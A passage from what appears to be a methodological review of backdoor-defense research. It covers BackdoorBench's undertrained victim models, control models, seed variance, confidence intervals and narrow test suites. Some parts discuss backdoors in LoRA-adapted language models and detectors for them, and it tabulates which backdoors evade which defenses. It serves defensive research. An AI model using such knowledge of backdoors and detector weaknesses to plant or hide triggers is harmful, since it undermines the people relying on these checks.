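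Xu and colleagues do not name a cause. They did not try 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, so the number of epochs might explain the result by itself or only in combination with the lower rate. The strength of the backdoor could also be the cause. Before any defense, the ASR was about 90% for victims trained with the full BackdoorBench recipe and 94% to 95% for those trained with only the new learning rate. With three victims per recipe, they could not separate these explanations.

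Their paper also describes the two setups inconsistently. The appendix on this experiment gives both the same architecture and lists only epochs and learning rate as differences. In the main text, however, BackdoorBench's victims are PreAct-ResNet18 networks with 10% of the images poisoned, while theirs are ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoned. A lower poisoning rate could well matter, since Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning fails at 5% and below. But the last row of the results table lists only epochs and learning rate as changed. If the network and the poisoning rate did stay the same there, the disagreement can be explained without them.

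### A learning rate that never falls

BackdoorBench should prevent such disagreements by giving researchers the same victim models to test on. Wu and colleagues built it because varied settings in earlier work had led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. However, Xu and colleagues found that some of its models are undertrained.

Training usually starts with a fairly high learning rate, which lets the model improve quickly, and ends with a low one, which lets the weights settle. BackdoorBench's default is a cosine schedule. If η₀ is the starting rate and *T* the number of epochs, the rate after *t* epochs is

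$$\eta_{\text{cosine}}(t)=\frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

With η₀ = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the rate is 0.005 after 50 epochs and about 0.0002 after 90. A step schedule instead keeps the rate constant and multiplies it by a factor γ, which is less than 1, at chosen epochs called milestones:

$$\eta_{\text{step}}(t)=\eta_0\,\gamma^{k(t)},\qquad k(t)=\text{number of milestones reached by epoch } t$$

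Three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, use a step schedule that lowers the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. But BackdoorBench trains the attacked models for only 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, so the first drop comes just as training ends and the learning rate is 0.01 throughout. The attacks' original code lowers the rate at the same epochs but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

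The effect is visible on the public leaderboard. At poisoning rates up to 5%, the models attacked with these three methods are the three least accurate in 30 of 31 combinations of rate and architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With PreAct-ResNet18, they are on average 2.1 points less accurate than the other attacked models on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points less on CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning such a victim on clean images continues its unfinished training. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at a 10% poisoning rate, the victims' accuracies before the defense are up to 31 points apart. After fine-tuning or NAD, they are within 3.5 points of each other. Each of these defenses brings the model to roughly its own level of accuracy *L*, wherever the model started:

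$$\text{reported loss}\approx\text{victim's accuracy before the defense}-L$$

If a defense brings victims to a final accuracy *L* of 93% wherever they start, a victim that starts at 94% seems to lose one point and one that starts at 90% seems to gain three. On PreAct-ResNet18, Xu and colleagues found such a level for fine-tuning, NAD, FT-SAM and SAU, but not for I-BAU. On VGG19 with batch normalization, the final accuracies still differed by 1.72 points depending on the starting model.

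The defense effectiveness rate does not reflect these gains because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero loss. In the leaderboard results for five defenses, accuracy rose in 13 of 15 cases for the three undertrained victims and in none of the 25 cases for victims that were trained properly and not otherwise damaged.

### A control model without a backdoor

The accuracy a victim loses during a defense combines two effects, the removal of the backdoor and whatever the defense does to any model. To measure the second effect alone, Xu and colleagues run the same defense on a control model, which has the same recipe, schedule and seed as the victim but practically no poisoned images:

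$$\text{control's loss}=\text{control's accuracy before the defense}-\text{control's accuracy after it}$$

They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the control models for most attacks were trained with ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues use a control only if the trigger works on less than 5% of images before the defense. With ten poisoned images, the Blended trigger worked on 11% to 16% of images, compared with 2% to 3% in models trained without it, so the controls for Blended were trained with a single poisoned image. Xu and colleagues also bypassed BackdoorBench's restriction and trained some controls with no poisoned images, which changed the measured loss by at most 0.35 points.

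Comparison with the controls can change how a result looks even when the victims are well trained. In the BadNets experiment with 11 seeds, SAU lowered the victims' accuracy by 1.39 points, about half as much as it lowered the controls'. Fine-pruning appeared to raise the victims' accuracy by 0.22 points, but it lowered the controls' by 1.05. Fine-tuning lowered the victims' accuracy by 1.01 points and the controls' by 0.13.

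These numbers matter to someone who does not know whether a model has a backdoor. If the probability is *p*, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\times\text{control's loss}+p\times\text{victim's loss}$$

For the BadNets results above, fine-tuning reduces accuracy less than fine-pruning does if *p* is below about 43%, and more if *p* is higher. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defenses whose order changes in this way. However, they chose this analysis after a planned test failed, and no pair reversed reliably on WaNet or Blended.

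The BadNets controls started 2.06 points more accurate than the victims, and a lower start by itself changes how much accuracy a model loses. Subtracting the control's loss from the victim's therefore would not isolate the loss due to removing the backdoor. To estimate the effect of a lower start, Xu and colleagues made clean models less accurate in two ways. They trained some with 1% or 3% of the labels wrong, which the defenses partly repaired, and others on only 90% or 75% of the data, which the defenses mostly did not repair. With a correction based on the first group, 64% of the reported loss would be due to the backdoor; with one based on the second, the figure would be −3%. Because the two results differ so much, Xu and colleagues report the control's loss beside the victim's and make no correction.

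A separately trained clean model with the same recipe can sometimes replace the matched control. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points, which is small enough to detect a two-point gain but too large to measure fine-tuning's 0.13-point loss. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, whose results vary more from run to run, the average error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points.

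### Swapping the two schedules

WaNet and BadNets differ in more than their training schedules, so the apparent gains on WaNet could have come from the attack itself. To separate the effects of attack and schedule, Xu and colleagues trained victims and controls for both attacks under both schedules, changing nothing else. They then ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on all of these models. The table gives averages over the three defenses, and negative losses are gains.

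| Attack | Learning rate | Control's accuracy before the defense | Control's loss | Victim's loss | Successful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | constant (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 points | −3.07 points | 21 of 24 |
| WaNet | cosine | 94.18% | +0.78 points | −0.25 points | 33 of 33 |
| BadNets | cosine (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71% | +0.50 points | +0.96 points | 33 of 33 |
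| BadNets | constant | 91.09% | −2.08 points | −2.78 points | 15 of 33 |

In the last row, the victim's loss covers only the 15 successful removals, while the other rows cover all attempts. The first row has 24 attempts instead of 33 because the WaNet backdoor did not take hold properly in three of the 11 victims. With the cosine schedule, it took hold in all 11.

The three defenses seem to improve the accuracy of a control model, which has no backdoor to remove, when it was trained with a constant learning rate, whichever attack's code trained it. They reduce its accuracy when it was trained with the cosine schedule. This pattern held for all 44 controls when the results were averaged over the defenses, and in 131 of the 132 individual results.

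The last column shows that the victim's schedule also affected whether the defenses worked, in addition to how much they seemed to reduce accuracy. When BadNets victims trained at a constant rate, the three defenses removed the backdoor in fewer than half of the attempts, compared with all attempts under the cosine schedule. Xu and colleagues treat this as an observation because they had designed the experiment to test the control's loss.

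Xu and colleagues wrote down their predictions for the new combinations before running them, though in their own file rather than a public registry. All three main predictions held, and the result also held at a 5% poisoning rate. At 1%, most of the attacks failed, and the team counted all four predictions for that rate as wrong.

Further tests make it unlikely that this effect is specific to WaNet or to one network. Letting the learning rate fall changed the control's loss from −2.01 to +0.87 points for BPP, and from −2.30 to +2.09 points for fine-tuning on VGG19 with batch normalization. The effect remains untested for Input-Aware because none of its five control models met the 5% limit.

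Xu and colleagues also deliberately reproduced the fault in another toolkit, BackdoorBox. Its WaNet victims train for 200 epochs, and the learning rate drops on schedule. When they stopped training after 100 epochs without moving the learning-rate milestones, the controls' starting accuracy was 8.61 points lower. Fine-tuning then seemed to add 6.10 points and NAD 7.23. Pruning without further training lowered accuracy under both schedules, which is consistent with the gains coming from additional training.

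Like the schedule, the poisoning rate can lower a victim model's starting accuracy. Raising the BadNets rate from 5% to 20% did so, and the reported accuracy loss fell for all eight defenses. Xu and colleagues had predicted that it would rise. They then predicted that the loss would fall for Blended and LF, where starting accuracy had risen slightly, but it did not. Nearly all of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the size of the effect on larger images is unknown.

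### Which published claims depend on the schedule

Xu and colleagues looked for the consequences of undertraining in the 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench. One of the researchers read the 48 papers that propose a defense against backdoors already in a model. Thirteen of these reuse the toolkit's attacked models, and none of the 48 mentions that the three attacked models are undertrained. In two papers, a claim that the defense does not reduce accuracy depends decisively on the affected results.

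The paper on TSBD, the method that resets suspicious weights, reports that average CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 91.34% before the defense to 91.70% after it. Without the two affected attacks, accuracy falls on average. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD's released code on WaNet controls, the defense raised accuracy by 1.11 points with BackdoorBench's schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points with the cosine schedule.

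The other is the CLIP-guided defense from 2025, whose developers report a 3.4% improvement in clean accuracy on WaNet. Running its code raised the controls' accuracy by 2.43 points with the constant learning rate and lowered it by 0.41 points with the cosine schedule. The gain on the controls was 66% of the gain on the victims, compared with 38% for TSBD. The rest of each gain occurred only in backdoored models.

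Both defenses may still remove backdoors as well as their papers report. The finding affects one statement about accuracy in each of these two papers, and 46 of the 48 papers contain no claim that depends decisively on the fault. One reader made these judgments, so the exact count is uncertain.

Rankings of defenses against one attack are also safe. Every defense starts from the same victim, so the starting accuracy cancels out when one compares two of them. If *A*₀ is the victim's accuracy and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the accuracies after two defenses, then

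$$(A_0-A_1)-(A_0-A_2)=A_2-A_1$$

Xu and colleagues recomputed the defense effectiveness rate with a BadNets control as the common reference, and none of the 28 pairs among eight defenses changed order. When they retrained the WaNet victims with the cosine schedule, three pairs changed order, but none of these differences was reliable across seeds. The fault does affect comparisons between attacks, such as a claim that a defense does less harm on WaNet than on BadNets, and any claim that a defense is better than no defense.

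The schedules were also public. In the 2022 BackdoorBench paper, Wu and colleagues distinguish attacks that only alter the training data from those that also control training, and they place WaNet and Input-Aware in the second group. According to Xu and colleagues, the paper exempts this group from the cosine schedule and lists the milestones for both attacks in its hyperparameter table. An attacker who controls training can hand over an undertrained model, and fine-tuning that model does improve its accuracy, but the gain comes from finishing the attacker's training. On average, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the WaNet controls from 91.50% to about 93.5%, which is below the 93.90% that the 2022 paper reports for the same architecture after normal training.

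## Random seeds and variation between runs

Training a network involves many random choices, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. This is why, when Xu and colleagues trained 11 victim models with BackdoorBench's original schedule, only eight learned the WaNet backdoor.

In a backdoor experiment, seeds determine at least five things:

| Random choice | What it can change |
|---|---|
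| The victim's initial weights | Which neurons end up carrying the backdoor |
| The order and augmentation of the training images | How well the victim learns the trigger and the ordinary task |
| Which training images the attacker poisons | The strength of the attack |
| Which trusted images the defender holds | How much of the victim's normal behavior the defense can check or restore |
| The defense's own draws, such as the starting point of a trigger search | Which neurons the defense removes, or which trigger it reconstructs |

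One seed often controls several sources of randomness. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adapt a language model to a task. In each run, one seed fixes the poisoned examples, the initial weights and the order of the data. A first sweep with one seed gave an attack success rate of 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. That could mean a sharp threshold, or a gradual rise in which some seeds succeed earlier than others. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed more seeds and smaller steps in the number of poisoned examples.

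Sharing a seed can also link choices that should be independent. This is how Xu and colleagues accidentally gave their defender exactly the images the attacker had poisoned. Using a separate random stream for each choice can avoid the problem.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of randomness affects the results of models without backdoors. On five tasks, they varied one source 200 times while holding the others fixed. The choice of data for training and testing caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data or repeating the hyperparameter search. A paper that varies only the initial weights therefore misses the largest source, although the proportions may differ for attack success.

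### Why the victim has to be retrained

The cheapest way to repeat an experiment is to train one victim and run the defense on it ten times. A simple model shows what this leaves out. Let the ASR after run *j* of the defense on victim *i* be

$$\text{ASR}_{ij}=\mu+v_i+d_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, *v* is the effect of the particular victim and *d* is the effect of the defense's own randomness. If their standard deviations are σ<sub>v</sub> and σ<sub>d</sub>, the average over *V* victims with *D* runs each has the variance

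$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{VD}$$

More runs on the same victim shrink only the second term. Suppose σ<sub>v</sub> is 20 points and σ<sub>d</sub> is 5. With ten runs on one victim, the average has a standard error of about 20 points, but a researcher would calculate 1.6 points because the ten results differ only through *d*. With one run on each of ten victims, the true standard error is 6.5 points, which the spread of the results estimates correctly.

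Xu and colleagues count one complete repetition, from choosing the poisoned images to training the victim model and running the defenses, as one unit. In their benchmark, Dunnett and colleagues drew ten different sets of trusted images for each victim model, which captures one source of variation. The benchmark's 288 attack scenarios partly compensate for the other sources, but they do not show how much the result in any one scenario would change with a new victim model.

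Victims with similar clean accuracy and ASR can also differ internally. For *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a study of how visible backdoors are in images and inside models, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 victims for four attacks with five seeds each. For BadNets, Blended and BPP, clean accuracy and ASR varied by less than half a point. Yet the highest channel-sensitivity score in the network, the kind of score that CLP uses to decide what to prune, typically varied by about 17% across seeds. The ranking of the four attacks by this score in one seed was almost unrelated to the ranking in another, with an average rank correlation of −0.07. CLP's results may vary less, because it compares each filter with others in its layer, but the models it prunes clearly differ between seeds.

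Researchers can make a similar mistake by treating models with the same attack as independent. Tajalli and colleagues had 76 backdoored models but only ten attacks, and models with the same attack share a trigger and an implementation. If the 76 models were treated as independent, two of the average correlations would differ reliably from zero. When they resampled whole attacks instead, the intervals for both correlations included zero.

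### How much attack success varies

Abad and colleagues ran each defense ten times on one configuration, BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5% (250 of the 50,000 training images). Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. A single run would therefore have been a poor test of whether those defenses worked. This was the lowest poisoning rate in the study, and results may vary less with more poisoned images.

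Some of the variation is present before any defense runs. WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% over five seeds in tests by Tajalli and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' 11 runs, the three failed victims had ASRs of 36.9%, 64.1% and 75.1%, while the other eight had ASRs between 93.8% and 98.8%. The failed victims had normal clean accuracy, so only a test with the trigger could reveal the failure. A defense evaluation with one seed would have had a 27% chance of using a failed victim.

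The cosine schedule eliminated these failures, but undertraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Tajalli and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, lowered the learning rate twice and still saw the wide range. They poisoned 5% of the images, while Xu and colleagues poisoned 10%, which may explain part of the difference.

The accuracy lost to a defense can also vary between seeds. On the 11 BadNets control models without a backdoor, ANP with BackdoorBench's threshold rule caused no loss for one seed and a loss of 8.84 points for another. The average loss was 2.49 points, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 4.60. For plain fine-tuning, the interval was only 0.06 to 0.21 points. Two or three seeds might be enough to estimate the accuracy loss from fine-tuning, but not from ANP.

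Other results vary little between runs. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports five runs with different random sets of trusted images. Average ASRs against four attacks were between 1.5% and 2.2%, with standard deviations of at most 0.8 points. The size of the set mattered far more. With 10 trusted images instead of the default 100, the ASR was 99.1% for Blended and 99.7% for WaNet. The paper gives no spread for those two figures, so it is unclear whether every set of ten images would fail or only an unlucky one.

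### A gap that disappeared with six seeds

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested defenses for federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant sends its update to a server, and a malicious one can plant a backdoor through its update. The shared model in this study detects attacks on computer networks. Tusar and Sazid compared an older defense, FLTrust, with their own RepGuard, which favors participants whose models behave like one the server trained on trusted data.

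On one dataset, a pilot with three seeds suggested a large and statistically significant gap between RepGuard and FLTrust. With six seeds, the average ASR was 40.0% with the best version of RepGuard and 58.6% with FLTrust, but the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.20).

In another experiment, where participants' data differed greatly, RepGuard's average ASR rose from 36% with three seeds to 48% with six. If the six include the original three, the three new seeds averaged 60%. FLTrust's ASR was 86%. RepGuard's advantage over FLTrust remained significant in a paired *t*-test (*p* = 0.008) but not in a rank-based test (*p* = 0.06).

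The arithmetic explains why three seeds are so few. The usual 95% interval for an average extends on each side by

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs and the factor *t* is larger for small samples. RepGuard's standard deviation in that test was 31 points. The interval is then ±77 points with three seeds, ±33 with six and ±22 with ten. A rank test does not need the bell-curve assumption behind this formula, but with three pairs of runs its two-sided *p*-value can never be lower than 0.25, even if one defense wins every time. With six pairs the minimum is 0.03.

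### When the average describes no run

Averages are especially misleading when a defense either works or fails. Consider an invented example in which ten complete runs leave these ASRs:

2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 98%, 98%

The mean is 21.2% and the standard deviation about 40 points, but no run came near 21.2%. An error bar of 40 points would extend from −19% to 61%, which includes impossible values and leaves out both failures. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that says authors should avoid symmetric error bars that run out of range and should state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Here the standard error is about 13 points, so "21.2 ± 13" would make the same ten runs look much more consistent.

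Abad and colleagues recommend repeated runs and suggest two further measures of spread, the interquartile range and the coefficient of variation. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the results. In this example those are all 2%, so the range is zero and does not reflect the failures. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1.9. It does reflect the failures, but a low mean also raises it, so a defense that leaves 1% ± 1 scores 1.0 and looks less stable than one that leaves 50% ± 10 and scores 0.2.

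Researchers who run only a few seeds will often miss failures that occur in only some runs. If a defense works in 80% of runs, a paper with one seed will report success 80% of the time. Three seeds will all succeed 0.8³ = 51% of the time. A researcher would need 14 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing two methods by the probability that one beats the other in a single run. This works well for ordinary accuracy but can mislead in security. A second hypothetical defense that always leaves a 10% attack success rate would lose to the first in eight runs out of ten, yet many defenders would prefer it because it never leaves the backdoor almost intact.

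A more useful report has three parts. It lists every run, with the ASR before and after the defense and the clean accuracy. It gives the share of runs in which the defense removed the backdoor, by a criterion fixed in advance. And it gives an interval for that share, since ten runs cannot determine it exactly. If *k* of *n* independent runs succeed, the limits *p<sub>L</sub>* and *p<sub>U</sub>* of an exact 95% interval solve

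$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

When every run succeeds, the upper limit is 100%. For the eight successes in the example, the interval runs from 44% to 97%. With ten successes out of ten, the lower limit would still be only 69%.

The success criterion also needs a minimum clean accuracy. An early version of Xu and colleagues' ANP code reduced some models to 10% accuracy, and their test counted these as successful removals.

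Xu and colleagues report results in nearly this form for 14 independently trained BadNets victims. The table adds the exact intervals to five of these results. As before, success means an ASR of at most 5%.

| Defense | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Mean ASR left | Highest ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 77% to 100% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
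| NAD | 13 of 14 | 66% to 99.8% | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 10 of 14 | 42% to 92% | 6.2% | 31.8% |
| ANP, at most two points of accuracy lost | 3 of 14 | 5% to 51% | 50.9% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 0.2% to 34% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

NAD and fine-tuning at the higher rate have nearly the same mean, but NAD clearly failed once. Fine-pruning 20% of channels succeeded on all eight victims in the same paper's smaller experiment. If its true success rate is 10 in 14, it would succeed eight times in a row about 7% of the time, so chance alone could explain the better result.

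### What papers report, and what repetition costs

No one appears to have counted how many backdoor defense papers report their seeds or error bars. Abad and colleagues recorded many features of 183 papers, including code, datasets and attacks, but not seeds or error bars. The nearest figures come from *NIPS* (2018), a general review of machine learning papers. Only 32% of those papers calculated confidence intervals for their results, and 3% ran a formal test against a suitable baseline. These figures are old and are weak evidence about current work on backdoors.

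Single runs are common even in studies that examine the field's methods. Abad and colleagues ran their main experiments once per configuration, as did Tajalli and colleagues. Each entry that Xu and colleagues took from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard comes from one seed.

Ten repetitions would extend the 170 days of computing behind Abad and colleagues' experiments to more than four and a half years, and tuning every method again for each repetition would take far longer. Bouthillier and colleagues found a partial solution, which is to tune once and randomize as many of the other sources of variation as possible. This comes closer to the ideal result than varying fewer sources, and it takes 51 times less computation than the ideal requires. One such source is the choice of poisoned images, and drawing new ones for each victim model adds almost nothing to the computation needed to train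 it.

Researchers can also divide a fixed budget better. If training a victim costs *c<sub>v</sub>* and one run of the defense costs *c<sub>d</sub>*, the variance formula above gives the best number of defense runs per victim:

$$D^{*}=\frac{\sigma_d}{\sigma_v}\sqrt{\frac{c_v}{c_d}}$$

With the earlier standard deviations of 20 and 5 points, and a victim that takes ten times as much compute as a defense run, the result is 0.8, so one run per victim is best. If the two standard deviations were equal, about three runs per victim would be best. Testing several defenses on the same victims can further reduce the compute needed for each comparison.

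Limited compute is a weak reason not to repeat runs on small images. Xu and colleagues logged at least 328 GPU-hours for their BackdoorBench experiments, about two weeks on one graphics card, and ran as many as 11 seeds per attack. Compute is a much stronger constraint for ImageNet-1K and large language models, where a few complete runs may use all that is available. Researchers there can test fewer combinations and repeat the ones their main claim depends on. If they can complete only one run, they can report that the defense removed the backdoor from one model, without claiming that it does so reliably.

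## Small and similar test suites

Repeated runs on one kind of backdoor show how reliably a defense handles only that kind. Researchers often build a defense on a pattern they saw in a few backdoored models and then test it on more models of the same kind. ABS, for example, looks for a single neuron that can push the output toward one label. Veldanda and Garg trained a CIFAR-10 model whose backdoor works only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, so that several neurons have to act together, and ABS missed it.

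### The number of tests and their variety

Suppose researchers test a detector on 100 backdoored models, 20 for each of five attacks. Models with the same attack share a trigger and usually a training recipe, so the detector tends to catch all of them or none. Let ρ measure this resemblance, from 0 (no more alike than models with different attacks) to 1 (always the same result). With *m* models per attack, *n* models give as much information about the average detection rate as

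$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 models are worth about 9.5. Another 100 models with the same five attacks would raise this only to 9.8, whereas spreading the original 100 over ten attacks would raise it to 18. The formula also assumes that the attacks are a random sample of those a defender might meet. Researchers usually pick attacks that are well known or have public code, so the true value is probably lower.

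TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, is a real example. Teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, tests in which the organizers also ran detectors on models from other rounds of the contest. These tests used three image-classification rounds from August 2020 to February 2021.

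One team's detectors did well on the August models they were built for, worse on the December models and poorly on the February ones. Another team's detectors did well on the December models and poorly on those from the other two rounds. In the February round, the detectors that the organizers examined did about as well on a further reserved set of models as on the test set. They had specialized in that round's kind of model rather than memorized the test models, and testing them on more models of the same kind would not have revealed this. Specialization was not inevitable, since some of the first team's later detectors worked well on both the February and August models and tolerably on the December ones.

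### What published defenses are tested on

Abad and colleagues counted the datasets, attacks and architectures in the 183 papers they surveyed:

| | Typical number in a paper | Most used |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3, rarely more than 6 | CIFAR-10 |
| Attacks | 1 to 5 | BadNets and Blended |
| Types of architecture | 1 to 3 | ResNet |

The five most used attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Most attacks in these papers are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker gives the poisoned images a false label, and most use a visible trigger. Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct, are rare. Many papers don't test their defenses against an adaptive attacker, and only nine of the 183 report any measure of how well the attack is hidden.

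The survey gives two versions of its best-known figure. In the introduction, over 73% of defenses are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while in the conclusion 73% are evaluated only on these two datasets. The second version can't be right, because the survey also found that papers most often use three datasets. If 73% of papers used only MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both, at most 27% could use three datasets, and either the papers with one dataset or the papers with two would make up at least 36.5%. The data therefore support the weaker version, that about three quarters of defenses are tested on at least one of these two easy datasets, often along with others. About 20% are tested on ImageNet-1K.

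CIFAR-10 is worth keeping because a shared dataset makes results easier to compare. A problem arises when the rest of the suite is too similar to it. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and PreAct-ResNet18 count as three architectures, but all are convolutional networks with the same kind of shortcut connections, which a defense might depend on.

### Nine backdoors, five defenses

The 2020 comparison by Veldanda and Garg covered five defenses and nine backdoored models, with widely varying triggers and attack goals. The table covers the three defenses that could be run on most of the models. It gives the ASR after fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, and the share of triggered images that STRIP let through. For models with three triggers, it gives the result for the trigger that the defense handled worst.

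| Backdoor | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each label shifted by one | 57% | failed | 99% |
| Digits, noise trigger, correct labels | 15% | 5% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, two shapes needed together | 99.6% | 99.8% | 22% |
| Traffic signs, sticky note | 99.7% | 12% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 46% | 29% | 99.95% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 96% | 38% | 10% |
| Faces, lipstick | 91% | 28% | 18% |
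| Faces, three triggers, one target label | 95% | 9% | 64% |
| Faces, three triggers, three target labels | 82% | 96% | 54% |

With 20% as the limit for success, fine-pruning worked against one of the nine backdoors, STRIP against two and Neural Cleanse against three. Four backdoors evaded all three defenses. The other two defenses, ABS and the method by Qiao and colleagues, could hardly be tested. ABS came as a program that accepted only CIFAR-10 and one architecture.

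The ranking of the defenses depends on which rows a researcher includes. STRIP would be the only defense to succeed if the tests covered just the sunglasses and lipstick models, but it would fail completely if they covered just the sticky note model. Each row covers a single model, so individual figures might change with another seed, but results as far apart as 10% and 100% are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

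### From small images to ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the dataset. On MNIST, NAD and PDB left an ASR of roughly 10% to 18% and kept accuracy above 90%. The table shows results for five defenses on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with 5% of the images poisoned, averaged over attacks and architectures. Without any defense, unattacked models averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K, and the attacks that successfully planted a backdoor worked on about 74% of triggered images on either dataset.

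| Defense | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| CBD | 46.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% | 58.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

After NAD, the model's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand classes. CBD, which changes how the model trains, and Spectral Signatures, the filter by Tran and colleagues, both reduced accuracy and left most of the backdoor in place.

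NAD's 50% is probably not a real attack success rate (ASR), since NAD had the same "ASR" on unattacked models. At one poisoning rate its figure was 42.9% (3/7), and another defense that had destroyed accuracy scored 57.1% (4/7) and 62.5% (5/8). Such fractions would result if each ruined model gave every image the same label and that label was the attacker's in about half of the runs.

Metasift showed the opposite pattern. It worked on ImageNet-1K at every poisoning rate, with accuracies between about 66% and 80% depending on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy never exceeded 13%, and the ASR rose from 8.3% to 68.3% as the poisoning rate increased. Success on a hard dataset therefore does not imply success on an easier one. Testing on only one of these datasets would have led a researcher either to reject the only method that handled ImageNet-1K or to recommend one that ruins models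 on CIFAR-100.

The same is true of attacks. On CIFAR-100, the incompatibility clustering defense left an average ASR of 93.8% against BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the study. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, Metasift and AIBD had the lowest ASRs, but only because they cut accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 22% with 53% accuracy.

Most of these defenses were developed on convolutional networks, so they were also tested on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-100, TR left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% on the transformer ViT-B/16. Without a defense, the average ASR over the five attacks was similar on the two networks, at 75% and 77%. On MNIST, many defenses that preserved the accuracy of convolutional networks severely reduced the transformer's accuracy. Metasift,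 however, kept high accuracy and an ASR near zero on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1K.

Even this suite is narrower than its list of conditions suggests. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor and Narcissus had an ASR below 2% without a defense, which leaves only three effective attacks, BadNets, Blended and WaNet, all dirty-label. The defenses also ran at their default settings, so some of the failures might disappear with tuning.

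### Ten detections out of ten

For detectors, each model counts as one test, and suites are often very small. Abad and colleagues used ten backdoored models in their own detection experiment. If a detector catches all *n* backdoored models in a test, the formula for the lower end of the exact 95% interval simplifies to

$$p_L=0.025^{1/n}$$

If a detector catches every backdoored model in a test, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 69% with ten models, 83% with 20 and 96% with 100. It would have to catch 72 out of 72 to put the lower end at 95%. Ten models are also too few to compare detectors. If one detector catches all ten and another catches seven of the same ten, an exact test on the three models where they differ gives *p* = 0.25.

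Detectors need a separate test on clean models, because one that flags every model would also catch ten backdoors out of ten. If a detector raises no false alarms on ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor. At that rate, the detector would flag about 305 of the 990 clean models, so even if it caught all ten backdoors, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

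Both the number and the variety of clean models mattered in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which proposes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. Its published false-alarm rate was measured on clean models trained with a single recipe. When the researchers tried other recipes, the detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

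This is good practice, since the researchers looked for the failure themselves and found a plausible fix. But zero false alarms in six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 46%. The detector's results were also less clear-cut on models other than SmolLM2, on which it was developed. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2 scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, while the lowest scores for backdoored versions of GPT-2 and Qwen were 1.96 and 1.34 times the threshold. The Qwen threshold depended on one clean model.

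### Suites for language models

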